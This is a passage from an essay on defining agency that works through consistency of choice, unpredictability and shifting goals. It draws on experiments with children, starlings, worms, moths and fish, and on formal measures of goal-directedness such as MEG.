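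The biologists McNamara, Trimmer and Houston showed with a mathematical model that natural selection can favour both loops and decoy effects, even in an animal that gets food as fast as possible. This is because the food on offer now may soon disappear, and a better option may soon return. For example, a bird that sees ripe berries nearby may do well to skip a nut that takes a long time to open, even if it doesn't eat the berries now, because they are a sign of what it could soon be eating instead. Such a bird is better at getting food than one with a fixed ranking of nuts, seeds and berries. A definition of agency that required consistent choices would exclude the bird for behaviour that helps it get food.

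Hunger probably doesn't explain the 7-year-olds' violations. They made all their choices in about nine minutes and ate nothing in between.

### A utility function for anything

If the definition allows no violations, it excludes most 7-year-olds, at least some animals and many adults. In Harbaugh's experiment, 35% of the undergraduates broke GARP. In Reinhard Sippel's, 24 of 42 students did so when choosing among eight goods. The figure was only 9% in an experiment on sharing money. But all these tests were short, and over a lifetime of choices surely everyone contradicts themselves somewhere, so the strict definition would leave no human agents.

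One can avoid this by allowing the utility function to rank whole histories instead of snacks. A history h is a complete record of the situations a system has been in and what it did in each. For any system, we can define

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is one that the system's policy allows in that situation, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The system always gets 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises this function whatever it does. A stone, for example, maximises a utility function that gives 1 to lying still. By the same reasoning, the child who went round in a circle with the fruit valued histories in which she picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple, and she wanted to hand over three stickers for an apple she already had.

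On this reading everything is an agent, so we learn nothing by calling something an agent. We cannot write down the utility function until we know what the system would do in every situation, so we can never use it to predict anything new. This reading also makes coherence arguments useless, because no sequence of trades can count as a loss to someone who values exactly that sequence.

GARP avoids this only because economists decide in advance what the outcomes are and whether more is better. Harbaugh's experiment relies on the assumptions that a box of juice is worth the same to a child whichever menu it comes from, and that two boxes are better than one. These are sensible assumptions about what hungry children want, but they do not follow from the idea of maximising utility.

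### Allowing for circumstances

A less extreme option is to let utility depend on circumstances such as hunger. This seems reasonable for the starlings, because Schuck-Paim and colleagues changed the birds' food intake separately and saw their preferences change. There is similar evidence for the worms. Iwanir and colleagues found that a moderate amount of diacetyl throughout the air turned the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole into repulsion, while trimethylthiazole in the air did not affect their attraction to diacetyl. Trimethylthiazole with diacetyl nearby is apparently a different option for a worm than trimethylthiazole without it.

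It is hard to know how finely to distinguish outcomes, though. If "an apple when the alternative is a banana" is a different outcome from "an apple when the alternative is a cherry", the child's loop disappears, and so does every other loop. Yet the alternatives sometimes do matter. Schuck-Paim and colleagues mention someone who takes a mango from a basket with many mangoes and one apple, but an apple when there are equal numbers of both. This person may prefer apples but think it rude to take the last one.

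We could require independent evidence that the circumstance matters, as there is for the starlings. That would stop us from inventing a new circumstance for every contradiction. But we accept politeness as an explanation because we already think of the person as someone with goals, and we expect such a person to care about manners. We would be much less sure which circumstances to allow for a bee.

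### Allowing for mistakes

Another option is to allow small contradictions. Economists often use Afriat's index, which measures the share of a budget that someone doesn't waste through inconsistent choices. In the shop with cheap biscuits, the child spent six coins on 3 grapes, though her choice in the other shop suggested that she preferred 3 biscuits, which would have cost three coins here. She wasted half her money, so her index is 0.5. Someone who never contradicts herself gets 1.

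Harbaugh's 7-year-olds averaged 0.93, the 11-year-olds 0.96 and the undergraduates 0.94, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for random choosers. If an agent had to score at least 0.9, the average 7-year-old would qualify. But in the experiment with grapes, mandarins and biscuits, the sixth-graders averaged 0.75 and the kindergarten children 0.60. Sixth-graders in the two experiments are presumably agents to the same degree, so the threshold would have to depend on the menus.

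Measurement error also affects the results. In an early experiment at a psychiatric hospital, between 5% and 50% of the patients violated revealed preference when shopping at the hospital store, depending on how the researchers allowed for errors in the records. It would be strange if a patient's agency depended on such errors.

A better test is to compare each group with random choosers who face the same menus. Children of every age in both experiments did better than chance, which is good evidence that their preferences guided their choices. But each child made only nine or 11 choices, so the evidence about any one child is weak.

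Tolerating some inconsistency also doesn't exclude systems that are consistent for trivial reasons. A machine that always takes the option with the most juice would score a perfect 1, higher than nearly three-quarters of the 7-year-olds. A ball that always rolls to the lowest point within reach is also consistent, because its movements fit a ranking of resting places by height.

### Keeping the function simple

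One could instead limit how complicated the utility function may be, much as Orseau and colleagues give less weight to goals that take longer to describe. This rules out the function over histories, which has to include everything the system would do. *C. elegans* would probably still qualify, because Katzen and colleagues found that a standard utility function from economics, widely used for human shoppers, fitted the worms' average choices well.

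Simple functions fit simple systems best. "More juice is better" is enough to describe the juice machine's choices, but describing a child who likes grapes in the morning, biscuits at her grandmother's and whatever her brother is having takes a much longer function. A strict limit on length would count the machine as an agent and might exclude the child. To prevent that, we would have to check whether the function is simpler than a direct description of the system's behaviour. This check is useful, but it tests prediction, and a system could pass despite a few contradictory choices.

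### Rankings with gaps

Perhaps the definition should not require a complete ranking. The young children in Brocas's experiments had far fewer loops when a choice involved their favourite or least favourite toy, and most of their loops were among the toys they ranked in between.

Some of these loops may come from indifference. Suppose a child does not care which of three toys she gets, but has to pick one from each pair. If she picks at random, two of the eight equally likely patterns of choices are loops, so she will appear irrational a quarter of the time. In *Early Education, Preferences, and Decision-Making Abilities*, Cardim, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by letting children press an equals sign if they liked both toys the same. The 2,113 children, from Rio de Janeiro and mostly aged 9 to 13, chose between every pair of six toys on a tablet. Even with the equals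 sign, children with higher IQs had fewer violations, though the correlation was weak (0.17), so indifference is unlikely to explain all of them.

A child who always takes the yo-yo when she can is pursuing the yo-yo, however she chooses between a flute and a skipping rope. We could say that an agent needs some stable preferences that guide its choices, even if the rest of its ranking has gaps or loops. This weaker condition would include the 5-year-olds and starlings, and perhaps *C. elegans*. But it would no longer identify a single utility function, since many functions could rank the yo-yo first and differ on everything else. We would also need another condition to exclude the ball and the juice machine, which easily meet this one.

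## Does unpredictable behaviour count against agency?

Unpredictable behaviour seems to count against agency only when it comes from noise in the nerves or muscles. The lucerne moth is hard to predict during a bat attack, although it presumably wants the same thing throughout, whereas a child who always takes the yo-yo is easy to predict. An observer who knows an animal's goal may fail to foresee its actions because the animal has found a way to the goal that the observer hadn't thought of, or because it does better when nobody can tell what it will do next.

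### Predicting the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is better than an ordinary grandmaster. A weak player cannot tell the two players' moves apart, because in any position they can only look for the best move, and so they make the same guess for both. But the belief can still be tested, because it implies that Kasparov will win.

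Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can confidently predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict a single turn. The visitor only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. Similarly, a father who hides the biscuit tin on top of the fridge can predict that biscuits will go missing, even though he may not foresee that his four-year-old will push a chair across the kitchen or send her grandmother to get them.

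This seems to conflict with the claim that the more agentic a being is, the better its goals predict its actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* suggests how to reconcile them. As an agent gets more capable than we are, we become less sure of its actions and more sure of their outcome. If we could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov, we could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves ourselves. The exception is a domain so simple that we already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, where a better player is more predictable.

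So the two claims agree only when there is a single best action and the observer can work out what it is. If the biscuit tin is on the floor in plain view, a toddler who is better at getting biscuits will predictably walk straight to it. If the tin is on top of the fridge, a cleverer child is harder to predict.

Arbital also describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue. For every position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You are just as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but you expect a very different game. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and you should expect to lose sooner, whereas if RandomBlue makes the same move, the move is probably bad and you should expect to win sooner.

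The amount of surprise in a system's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a goal. A better guide is whether the surprising behaviour tends to turn out well for the system.

### Pinballs, coins and thermostats

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, whatever path it takes. The path is hard to predict. According to AI Impacts, a research group, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks the ball bounces off.

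Another reader replied that if you know how likely the ball is to go each way at each bounce, you can work out that it will reach the bottom. To work out that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to, because your guesses about each of his moves aren't enough.

A commenter on a later rerun of the essay raised the case of a coin. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of many tosses will be heads. That prediction is very weak because most possible sequences fit it. There is a 96% chance of getting between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses because 96% of all possible sequences contain that many. Very few possible sequences of movements end with a four-year-old on a chair holding a biscuit, so predicting that outcome is a much stronger prediction.

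Another reader pointed out that when a thermostat controls the heating, we can predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. We would expect an agent to reach a predictable end by unpredictable means, but simple control systems do this too.

### When the observer is cleverer

Demski's essay *Vingean Agency* describes a notion of agency based on unpredictability. In its scenario, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows, and perhaps more. He cannot predict what she will do, so he can only narrow it down by considering what would serve her goals. If Bob becomes cleverer than Alice and can work out her every step, she no longer has this kind of agency.

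A toddler would then be an agent to her baby brother but hardly to her mother, who knows her behaviour well. In a similar example from Demski, ants have very little of this agency for someone who understands how they find the food in a house. Even that person, though, will usually find it easier to think that ants find food.

A toddler still has goals even if her mother can predict her, just as an infant would still be an agent if neuroscientists could predict her every movement. Demski suggests that all agents might be unpredictable in this sense from *some* perspective. That would include toddlers and ants, and presumably also thermostats, to someone who doesn't know how they work.

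### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random. The measure does not require us to predict every action.

To calculate it, we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that the animal always does the best thing. For each level of success it could have, they take the policy that reaches that level but is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this policy gives option d in situation s the probability

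π*(d | s) = exp(β u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β u(d′, s)),

where u is the expected utility of an option, and the sum covers all the options. The number β says how strongly the goal affects the choice. If β is zero, every option is equally likely, and if it is very large, the system almost always takes the best one.

If π is the animal's actual policy and it has n options each time, then

MEG(π) = max E[ Σ (ln π*(D | s) − ln(1/n)) ].

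D is the option the animal takes, the sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the animal follows π. The maximum means that we use the value of β that best predicts the animal's decisions.

In the running example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction uses β = ln 2, which also gives a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is

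0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Random guessing gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that ignores the cheese and picks a side at random scores zero. A MEG score of zero means there is no evidence of a goal, whereas the agent-or-device test had to classify a randomly moving triangle as either an agent or a device.

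A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be accidental, but they note that the mouse could be given a negative score instead.

The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. When the researchers extended the goal from one square to several, even the best policy scored lower for that goal, because more policies would do well. By the same reasoning, a toddler who finds a biscuit in a room full of biscuits gives little evidence that she was looking for one.

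### The moth's score

Suppose that a moth always dodges when it hears a bat, and turns left or right with equal probability. Suppose too that both directions are equally safe, and that flying on is dangerous. MEG then depends on which options the observer distinguishes:

| Options | What the moth does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Half the time each | 0 |
| Dodge or fly on | Always dodges | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
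| Left, right or fly on | Left or right, half the time each | ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.41 |
| Nine ways of dodging, or fly on | Each way of dodging equally often | ln 10 − ln 9 ≈ 0.11 |

The same moth, behaving in the same way, can get either the lowest or the highest possible score for a choice between two options. Its score gets closer to zero as we distinguish more ways of dodging, even though it always dodges.

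"Dodge or fly on" seems the fairest variable to use, because that difference matters to a moth that wants to escape. Its choice between two equally safe directions isn't evidence of whether it wants to escape. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides, so a low score doesn't show that there is no goal. But we had to guess the moth's goal before we could tell which variable was relevant, and some critics conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

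A badly chosen variable can also make the score too high. If we allow goals about the moth's own movements, a moth that always turned left would get a perfect score for wanting to turn left. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend looking for goals among the effects of its actions, such as whether the moth survives.

Real moths don't always dodge. Nakano and Mason's moths took evasive action in 91% of trials at the loudest call level, which would give a score of 0.39. At the faintest level, they did so in only 22%, which gives 0.17 but with a negative β, as if they wanted the bat to catch them. More plausibly, dodging has drawbacks and a faint call means that the bat is far away. Including those drawbacks in the utility function could make flying on the better choice, and the moths would then score 0.17 for choosing it.

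### Why choose at random?

In *Protean defence by prey animals* (1970), the biologists Humphries and Driver discussed unpredictable behaviour that protects prey. "Protean" refers to Proteus, the Greek god who changed shape to avoid capture. The idea is that a predator can't prepare for a move it can't foresee. For example, falcons, dogs and fish can intercept a target by keeping it at a constant angle as they close in. *Adaptive Echolocation and Flight Behaviors in Bats Can Inspire Technology Innovations* explains that this works well if the target moves in a straight line, but that the pursuer never settles on the right angle if the target moves erratically.

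Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why randomness can be the best policy. Suppose a bat and a moth must each turn left or right at the same moment, and the bat catches the moth if they turn the same way. If the moth always turns left, a bat that has learned this will always catch it. If the moth turns left with probability p, a bat that knows p will turn to the likelier side, and the moth will escape with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. This probability is highest when p is one half, and the moth then escapes half the time whatever the bat does.

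A policy of this kind is called a mixed strategy, and the probabilities need not be equal. Suppose there is a tree on the left, where the moth has an even chance of escaping even if the bat follows it. It might seem that the moth should now always go left, but then the bat would too, and the moth would escape only half the time. If it goes left with probability p, it escapes with probability

- 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p if the bat goes left, and
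- p if the bat goes right.

The moth's guaranteed chance of escape is highest when these are equal, which gives p = 2/3. It then escapes two times in three, whatever the bat does.

MEG handles this case badly. If the bat also plays as well as possible, left and right are equally good for the moth's escape, so a moth that plays the game perfectly scores zero on "left or right", just like one that flutters about aimlessly. The causal definition does better, because only the first moth goes left more often when the tree appears.

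Natural selection could have favoured moths whose nervous systems made them turn in a suitably unpredictable way, so the moth needn't know any game theory. Whether the randomness is the moth's own strategy is the same question that came up about its escape in general.

### How random is real escape?

Animals' escapes are often less random than they look. According to *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, a cockroach's first move is unpredictable, but it goes in one of a few typical directions, all between 90° and 180° from the threat, so the cockroach is not choosing at random between running away and running towards the danger. The same review describes jerboas, desert rodents that hop on two legs and keep changing gait, speed and direction as they flee. *Unpredictability of escape trajectory explains predator evasion ability and microhabitat preference* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues,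 2017) links such unpredictability to how well desert rodents escape predators.

*The anti-bat strategy of ultrasound absorption* reports that evasive action raises moths' chance of survival by 40–50% compared with earless species living in the same places. But this figure covers every kind of evasive action, so it doesn't show that unpredictability itself helps. Nakano and Mason note recent doubts about the widespread belief that bats miss moths because the moths fly erratically at the last moment.

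Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, directly tested the benefit of escaping unpredictably. A robot under a tank used magnets to move an artificial prey item, which fled when a blue acara, a predatory fish, came within 27 cm. Over 20 trials per fish, the prey always fled at the same angle for some fish and at random angles for others.

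The fish took about as long to catch random prey as predictable prey. Fish chasing predictable prey learned to approach faster when it was going to flee straight ahead of them, a direction that made it harder to catch. Fish chasing random prey always approached at a medium speed and accelerated harder during the chase, at least when the prey fled at a sharp angle to their approach. This extra acceleration may have used more energy.

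This is good evidence against the assumption that randomness always helps, though only for one kind of chase. The robot moved fairly slowly and in a straight line after its first turn, and blue acaras adjust their course as they pursue. Predators that strike from ambush usually can't adjust their course, so a random first move might work better against them. In other experiments, people trying to hit moving prey on a screen were less accurate when the prey turned abruptly and unpredictably.

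Szopa-Comley and Ioannou suggest that real animals may vary their escapes because of limits on their bodies or senses, or because several directions are equally good. Kawabata, Akada and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model*, found support for the last explanation in sea bream. They recorded 264 escapes by 23 fish from a dummy predator and calculated how much time the fish would have to spare in each direction. Their model included the time a fish needs to turn and the short distance of the predator's lunge. There were often two good directions, sideways from the predator's path or straight away beyond its reach, with worse ones in between.

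The fish took the better route 81% of the time when it saved more than 6 milliseconds, but only 55% of the time when it saved less than 2. With "better or worse route" as the variable, MEG would be about 0.21 in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The fish surely cared no less about escaping in the second case, but they had less reason to prefer one route. MEG's formula predicts that choices become more random as the difference in utility shrinks.

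Kawabata and colleagues think that the near ties also make the fish usefully unpredictable. They may be right, but it is hard to distinguish a fish that randomises to confuse its predator from one that can't tell which of two routes is a millisecond faster. An experimenter could test this by letting a predator learn a fish's habits. If the fish randomises for protection, it should spread its escapes more evenly across the routes once the predator begins to anticipate them.

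### Mere noise

Some variation in behaviour has no purpose, but other variation can easily be mistaken for this kind. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) discusses models in which an animal switches at random between units of behaviour, such as walking and sniffing, with the chance of each switch depending on what the animal is doing now. Early models of this kind fitted real animals poorly, but newer ones fit worms, young zebrafish and mice well if they also include hidden states, such as hunger. Some of what looked like noise was therefore due to changes in the animal that the observer hadn't taken into account.

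A change in behaviour can serve a goal even if it is truly random. If hunger doubles the chance that a mouse will go to its food in the next minute, we still can't say when it will go, but its need for food is affecting what it does. Noise counts against a goal only if it overwhelms this kind of influence. A toddler who wobbles at every step still gets to the biscuit tin. Her wobbling is no reason to deny that she wants a biscuit, just as an old man's shaky hand is no reason to deny that he is trying to thread a needle.

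### A perfect agent in new conditions

Even if there were no noise and we knew exactly what an agent wanted, we might be unable to predict its behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that always maximise expected utility according to an internal model of the world. They assume the agent is right about the effects of its actions in the conditions where we have watched it, and that we have seen the results of all its options there. They then ask what we can infer about its choices when conditions change.

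The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. We have watched it choose correctly for many patients. Now it has to treat patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level. Two models of the disease fit everything we have seen, but they imply opposite treatments for the new patients. We don't know which model the system has learned, so we can't tell which treatment it will choose.

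The same can happen with a child. Suppose a girl can ask either her father or her grandmother for a biscuit. When the television is on, her father agrees 90% of the time and her grandmother 10%. One day the television gets stuck on permanently. If the television itself made her father agree, she should ask him. But if he used to turn it on when he was in a good mood, and he agreed because of the mood, then the television being on is no longer a reason to ask him. She may believe either explanation, and we can't tell which from anything she has done so far.

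For a simple case like this, with two options that either succeed or fail, Bellot and colleagues' result implies that we can be sure she prefers her father only if

P(on and yes | father) + P(on and no | grandmother) > 1.

If the television used to be on 80% of the time, whoever she asked, the left-hand side is 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44, and we can rule out her asking her grandmother. If it was on only 40% of the time, the sum is 0.72 and we can't rule out either option. When the new condition is equally common whichever option she takes, the sum can exceed 1 only if that condition held more than half the time.

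Watching an agent in more environments narrows down what it might believe. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of past behaviour lets us rule out any of its options. Some predictions can become possible again if it learns what the new conditions are like. If the agent is only roughly right about the world, or only roughly maximises utility, as any child does, we need stronger evidence to rule out an option.

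Goals can still help us predict behaviour despite these results. Bellot and colleagues mention a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, which gives us some idea of what it might do as the climate changes. But if the bear responds to short days instead, it may hibernate in a warm winter with plenty to eat. Both explanations fit what it has done in every cold winter so far. If it surprised us in a warm one, we would learn what it had been responding to, but we couldn't conclude that it had never had a goal.

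### What unpredictability is evidence of

When a child or animal surprises us, the most likely explanation is often that it knew something we didn't, or that we didn't know what it believed. Its options may also have been about equally good, or it may have benefited from being unpredictable. None of these explanations counts against agency, and the last two may even require the child or animal to respond to what it could gain or lose.

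Random behaviour is evidence against an animal having a particular goal only when one option clearly serves that goal better, the animal can identify and take that option, and nobody is trying to anticipate its choice. A moth that was as likely to fly into a bat's mouth as away from it would meet these conditions. The lucerne moth doesn't, because a louder bat call makes it more likely to dodge, even though nobody can predict which way it will go.

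The toddler who abandons the biscuit tin to chase the cat is unpredictable in a different way, because her goal has changed. An observer who knew that she wanted a biscuit would have expected her to go on to the tin, which she could see clearly. She wasn't taking a cleverer route to the biscuit or trying to be hard to predict.

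## Can goals that shift or are invented in play still make an agent?

The toddler's change of goal counts against her being an agent only if an agent must keep the same goal. Orseau and colleagues looked at a similar case in the grid where they compared goals with reactions. They sent their triangle towards one balloon, turned it away before it arrived, and took it to the green balloon. The table gives the path's negative log likelihood under three assumptions, where a lower value means a better fit.

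| Assumption | Score |
|---|---|
| An agent with one fixed goal | 92.14 |
| A device | 64.49 |
| An agent that may switch goals | 30.30 |

If the agent can have only one goal, the path is about a trillion times as probable under reactions as under goals, but if the agent can switch goals, the path is about 700 trillion times as probable under goals as under reactions.

### What a change of mind costs

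An observer who could bring in a new goal for free whenever the old one stopped working could explain any path at all. Orseau and colleagues therefore make switching improbable, using a rule called a switching prior. After step t, the observer assumes that the system keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise picks one afresh. The chance of a fresh pick is one in two after the first step, but only one in 101 after the hundredth. The probability of never picking afresh is

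1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1).

If the goal never switches, allowing for switches adds at most ln(t + 1) to the score after t steps, which is about 3 after 20 steps. Each actual switch adds about ln(t + 1) + ln n, where n is the number of possible goals.

Suppose the toddler takes ten steps to the right towards the biscuit tin, notices the cat behind her, and takes ten steps to the left after it. The door and the window, which lie in other directions, are also possible goals. The formulas used to score the mouse in the corridor give her path a probability of about one in 880,000 if she is only reacting, one in 110 billion if she has a single goal, and at least one in 67,000 if she can switch goals. An observer who began with even odds on her being an agent should then be more than 90% confident that she is one.

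The observer may also recognise that there is a goal before knowing what it is. Between steps 3 and 19 of the triangle's path, the observer could tell that the triangle was not heading for the magenta balloon, but not which of the other balloons it was heading for.

### How often is too often?

Orseau and colleagues say that a system that switches goals still counts as an agent if it switches rarely. How rarely depends on how much better each step can be predicted from goals than from reactions. Suppose a child can move in four directions, has four possible goals, and takes the best step towards her current goal nine times out of ten. The table shows roughly how many steps she must spend on a new goal before the better predictions make up for the penalty for switching.

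| When she switches | If reactions give her best step a 25% chance | If reactions give it a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 steps | 5 steps | 12 steps |
| After 100 steps | 6 steps | 16 steps |
| After 1,000 steps | 9 steps | 23 steps |

If she regularly changes her mind sooner than this, reactions will eventually explain her behaviour better than goals do. If reactions predict her steps as well as her goals do, she will not count as an agent, however long she keeps each goal.

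The penalty for a switch rises the longer the observer watches. Using the figures in the middle column, if a child changed goals every eight steps, the gain from each new goal would outweigh the penalty for about the first 500 steps but not after that, even though her behavior hadn't changed. Nothing suggests that toddlers change goals less often the longer someone watches them. An observer could instead assume a constant chance of switching, one in eight per step for this child, and she would then continue to count as an agent.

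The toddler may not have changed her goal, since the cat may always have ranked above the biscuits. To check, we could let the cat leave through the cat flap. If the toddler's preferences are stable and she remembers the tin, she should go back to it. If she sits down and plays with the flap instead, we have to say either that she has a new goal or that the flap was also on the list of things she likes.

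### Taking the long way round

Toddlers can swap one ready-made goal for another. Older children also make up their own goals, and often make them needlessly hard to reach. Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, gave 38 four- and five-year-olds two things to get. In one room, a box of stickers stood at the centre of a spiral of coloured dots on the carpet. In the other, a cup of pencils stood on a low desk, and more pencils hung on the wall above the children's heads. They asked each child for help in one room ("maybe you could try to get a pencil", for example) and invited the child to play a game of getting the object in the other.

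In another experiment, children looked either for a ball, which was in a single drawer or in one of twelve others, or for a musical button, which was on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. It makes sense to start with the smaller set, because a child who doesn't find the ball in the single drawer knows that it is among the twelve. The table shows how many children chose the larger set, which takes more effort to search.

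| Task | Costlier option | When asked to get or find it | When playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers, ages 4–5 | Taking a detour, hopping or tiptoeing | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils, ages 4–5 | Taking a pencil from the wall | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Ball or button, ages 4–5 | Starting with the larger set | 19 of 80 | 54 of 80 |
| Ball or button, age 3 | Starting with the larger set | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

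The difference for the pencils could be due to chance, but the difference for the stickers is hard to explain that way. In the search experiment, every child did the practical task before the game, so the order might have affected the results. Chu and Schulz varied the order with the stickers and pencils and found no sign that it mattered.

Most of the four- and five-year-olds knew that the larger set made the thing harder to find. When asked which set would be easier if they "really wanted" to find it, 59 of the 80 chose the smaller one, including most of those who had just chosen to play with the larger one.

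The children were also efficient within the rules they had set themselves. All 13 who went for a wall pencil as part of the game reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a detour to the stickers kept to the spiral. The twelfth strayed for a few steps, then returned and completed two full rounds. Chu and Schulz call such play "conditionally rational", meaning rational given a goal the child made up.

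If the observer considers only the goal "get the stickers", a child on the spiral takes one bad step after another, while the reaction "step onto the next dot" predicts her almost perfectly. She would look like a device, just as the wall-following triangle did. But the dots were also there for the 19 children the experimenter asked to get the stickers, and none of them followed the dots. A list of reactions would need separate entries for games and errands. The goal "get the stickers without leaving the dots" adds only one condition, and it also explains why the girl who strayed from the dots went back.

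The experimenters had put the dots there and suggested a game, so the goal was arguably partly theirs. This is less plausible for the children who added something of their own. One used a pencil to swat at another pencil, and one walked round the spiral backwards. Another went round five times, at one point taking the stickers and putting them back in the box before setting off again. An agent that wanted only to have the stickers would not put them back.

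### Dolphins and bubbles

Animals also do things in play that seem to serve no purpose. Chu and Schulz mention that dolphins blow nets of bubbles to catch fish and may keep blowing bubbles when there are no fish. They suggest this may be a useful behaviour that carries over into situations where it has no use. If so, the dolphins are more like a rat that presses a lever out of habit than like a child playing a game.

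We could find out more by running the causal test again with the bubbles as the outcome instead of the fish. If we made the bubbles break up at once, a dolphin that was only repeating a hunting routine should keep blowing much the same bubbles. A dolphin that was playing with them should try something different or lose interest.

Crows and primates sometimes deliberately balance on unstable branches, which makes moving about harder but may be good practice. Chu and Schulz think that other animals' play stays close to how the species normally moves and lives, whereas children can make a game out of almost anything. Animal play would then be less inventive than children's, but that wouldn't make it less goal-directed.

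### Childhood as a time for exploring

The children on the spiral gave up only a little time. In other experiments, children give up rewards because they keep trying new things instead of returning to what has worked. Psychologists distinguish random exploration, in which a child sometimes departs by chance from the option that looks best, from directed exploration, in which she picks an option because she is unsure about it.

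Researchers model directed exploration by adding a bonus for uncertainty:

value = expected reward + b × uncertainty.

If b is 0.5, an option with an expected reward of 30 and an uncertainty of 10 is worth 35, more than the 34.5 for an option with an expected reward of 34 and an uncertainty of 1. A "temperature" controls random exploration in the model. It is the inverse of β in the MEG formula, so a higher temperature makes choices more random.

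*Searching for rewards like a child means less generalization* (Schulz, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used this model to compare 55 children aged about 7 or 8, 55 aged about 9 to 11, and 50 adults. (The lead author is Eric Schulz, not Chu's co-author Laura Schulz.) Each person had 25 clicks to collect rewards from a grid of 64 hidden tiles, where neighbouring tiles tended to have similar rewards, and could click the same tile repeatedly. Adults clicked 14.5 different tiles on average, the older children 21.7 and the younger children 22.7. Someone clicking at random would click about 21 different tiles.

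The children earned less than the adults. According to the model, they valued uncertainty more and inferred less from neighbouring tiles, but their choices were not reliably more random. However, the older children predicted the rewards of unseen tiles as accurately as adults did, so poor understanding of the grid probably does not fully explain why they kept exploring.

Meder, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Development of directed and random exploration in children*, gave a similar task to 102 children aged 4 to 9, in which darker tiles meant larger rewards. Older children chose much less randomly than younger ones, but placed only slightly less value on uncertainty. Only about 7% of the children's clicks were on tiles they had already uncovered, compared with 32% for the adults in the study by Schulz and colleagues.

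*Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) reports data from 281 people aged 5 to 55. Randomness fell until about age 8 and directed exploration until about age 9, after which neither changed much. This would explain why Schulz and colleagues found no reliable difference in randomness among people aged 7 and over. But 131 of the participants came from the two earlier studies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

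According to Meder and colleagues, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues have suggested that children might behave like this because growing up resembles simulated annealing, a way for a computer to search for a good solution. The program starts "hot", trying many possibilities, including some that look worse than what it already has. It then gradually "cools" and settles on the best it has found. A program that started cold might get stuck on the first passable solution. Likewise, a child who tries many things may discover something that a more efficient child would miss.

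Liquin and Gopnik found that children explored more than adults, even though both expected exploration to be costly. What participants learned depended on the evidence they generated. Children given the kind of evidence adults tend to produce learned like adults, and adults given child-like evidence learned like children.

Something similar may happen in other apes. In *The ontogeny of exploratory object manipulation behaviour in wild orangutans*, young orangutans explored objects most often at about two years old, and almost never by the time they were weaned, at seven or eight.

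A preference for exploring may make sense over a lifetime even if it wastes clicks on a grid. Meder and colleagues suggest that their participants may have been better adjusted to the length of their lives than to the length of the game. This explains why exploring might benefit children, but it doesn't follow that a child explores in order to prepare for adulthood.

### Information, novelty or a goal made up to fit

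One could defend the view that agents optimise by saying that these children optimise for information instead of rewards, and for some behaviour this is convincing. Chu and Schulz describe experiments in which 11-month-olds saw an object seem to pass through a solid wall or float in the air. The infants tended to bang the first kind of object and drop the second, as if testing what was strange about it. Infants who were then shown a hole in the wall no longer explored in this way. The goal of finding out what is going on predicts which action infants choose and when they stop, which would be hard to match with a goal invented afterwards.

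The evidence from the grids is weaker. When Giron and colleagues removed the uncertainty bonus from their model, it could no longer reproduce how five- to eight-year-olds earned less towards the end of a round. That is a good reason to include the bonus, but among five- and six-year-olds it was unclear which version best predicted individual choices. This age group also uncovered more tiles than random choosers would, but the best tiles they found were worse than those older people found.

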